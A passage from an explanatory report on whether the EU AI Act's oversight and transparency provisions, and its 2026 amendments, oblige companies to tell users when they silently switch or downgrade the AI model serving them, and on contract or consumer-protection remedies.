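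None of these texts expressly requires a company to tell users that it has switched models. Article 14 doesn't mention naming the model or announcing a fallback. A regulator could argue that people can't "duly monitor" a high-risk system if it becomes less capable without notice, but that would be an interpretation. The Act's separate transparency duties cover things like telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking generated content. Most of them apply from August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. They don't require the company to say which model is answering.

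A company that charges for one model and supplies another might breach a contract or consumer protection law, depending on what it promised. The customer would need evidence, which is hard to get for a closed model. The 2026 amendments could help regulators get evidence, because the EU's AI Office can now order certain companies to provide access to their AI systems and can appoint outside experts to help. But the Office can use what it learns only to enforce the AI Act, which has no explicit rule about model switches.
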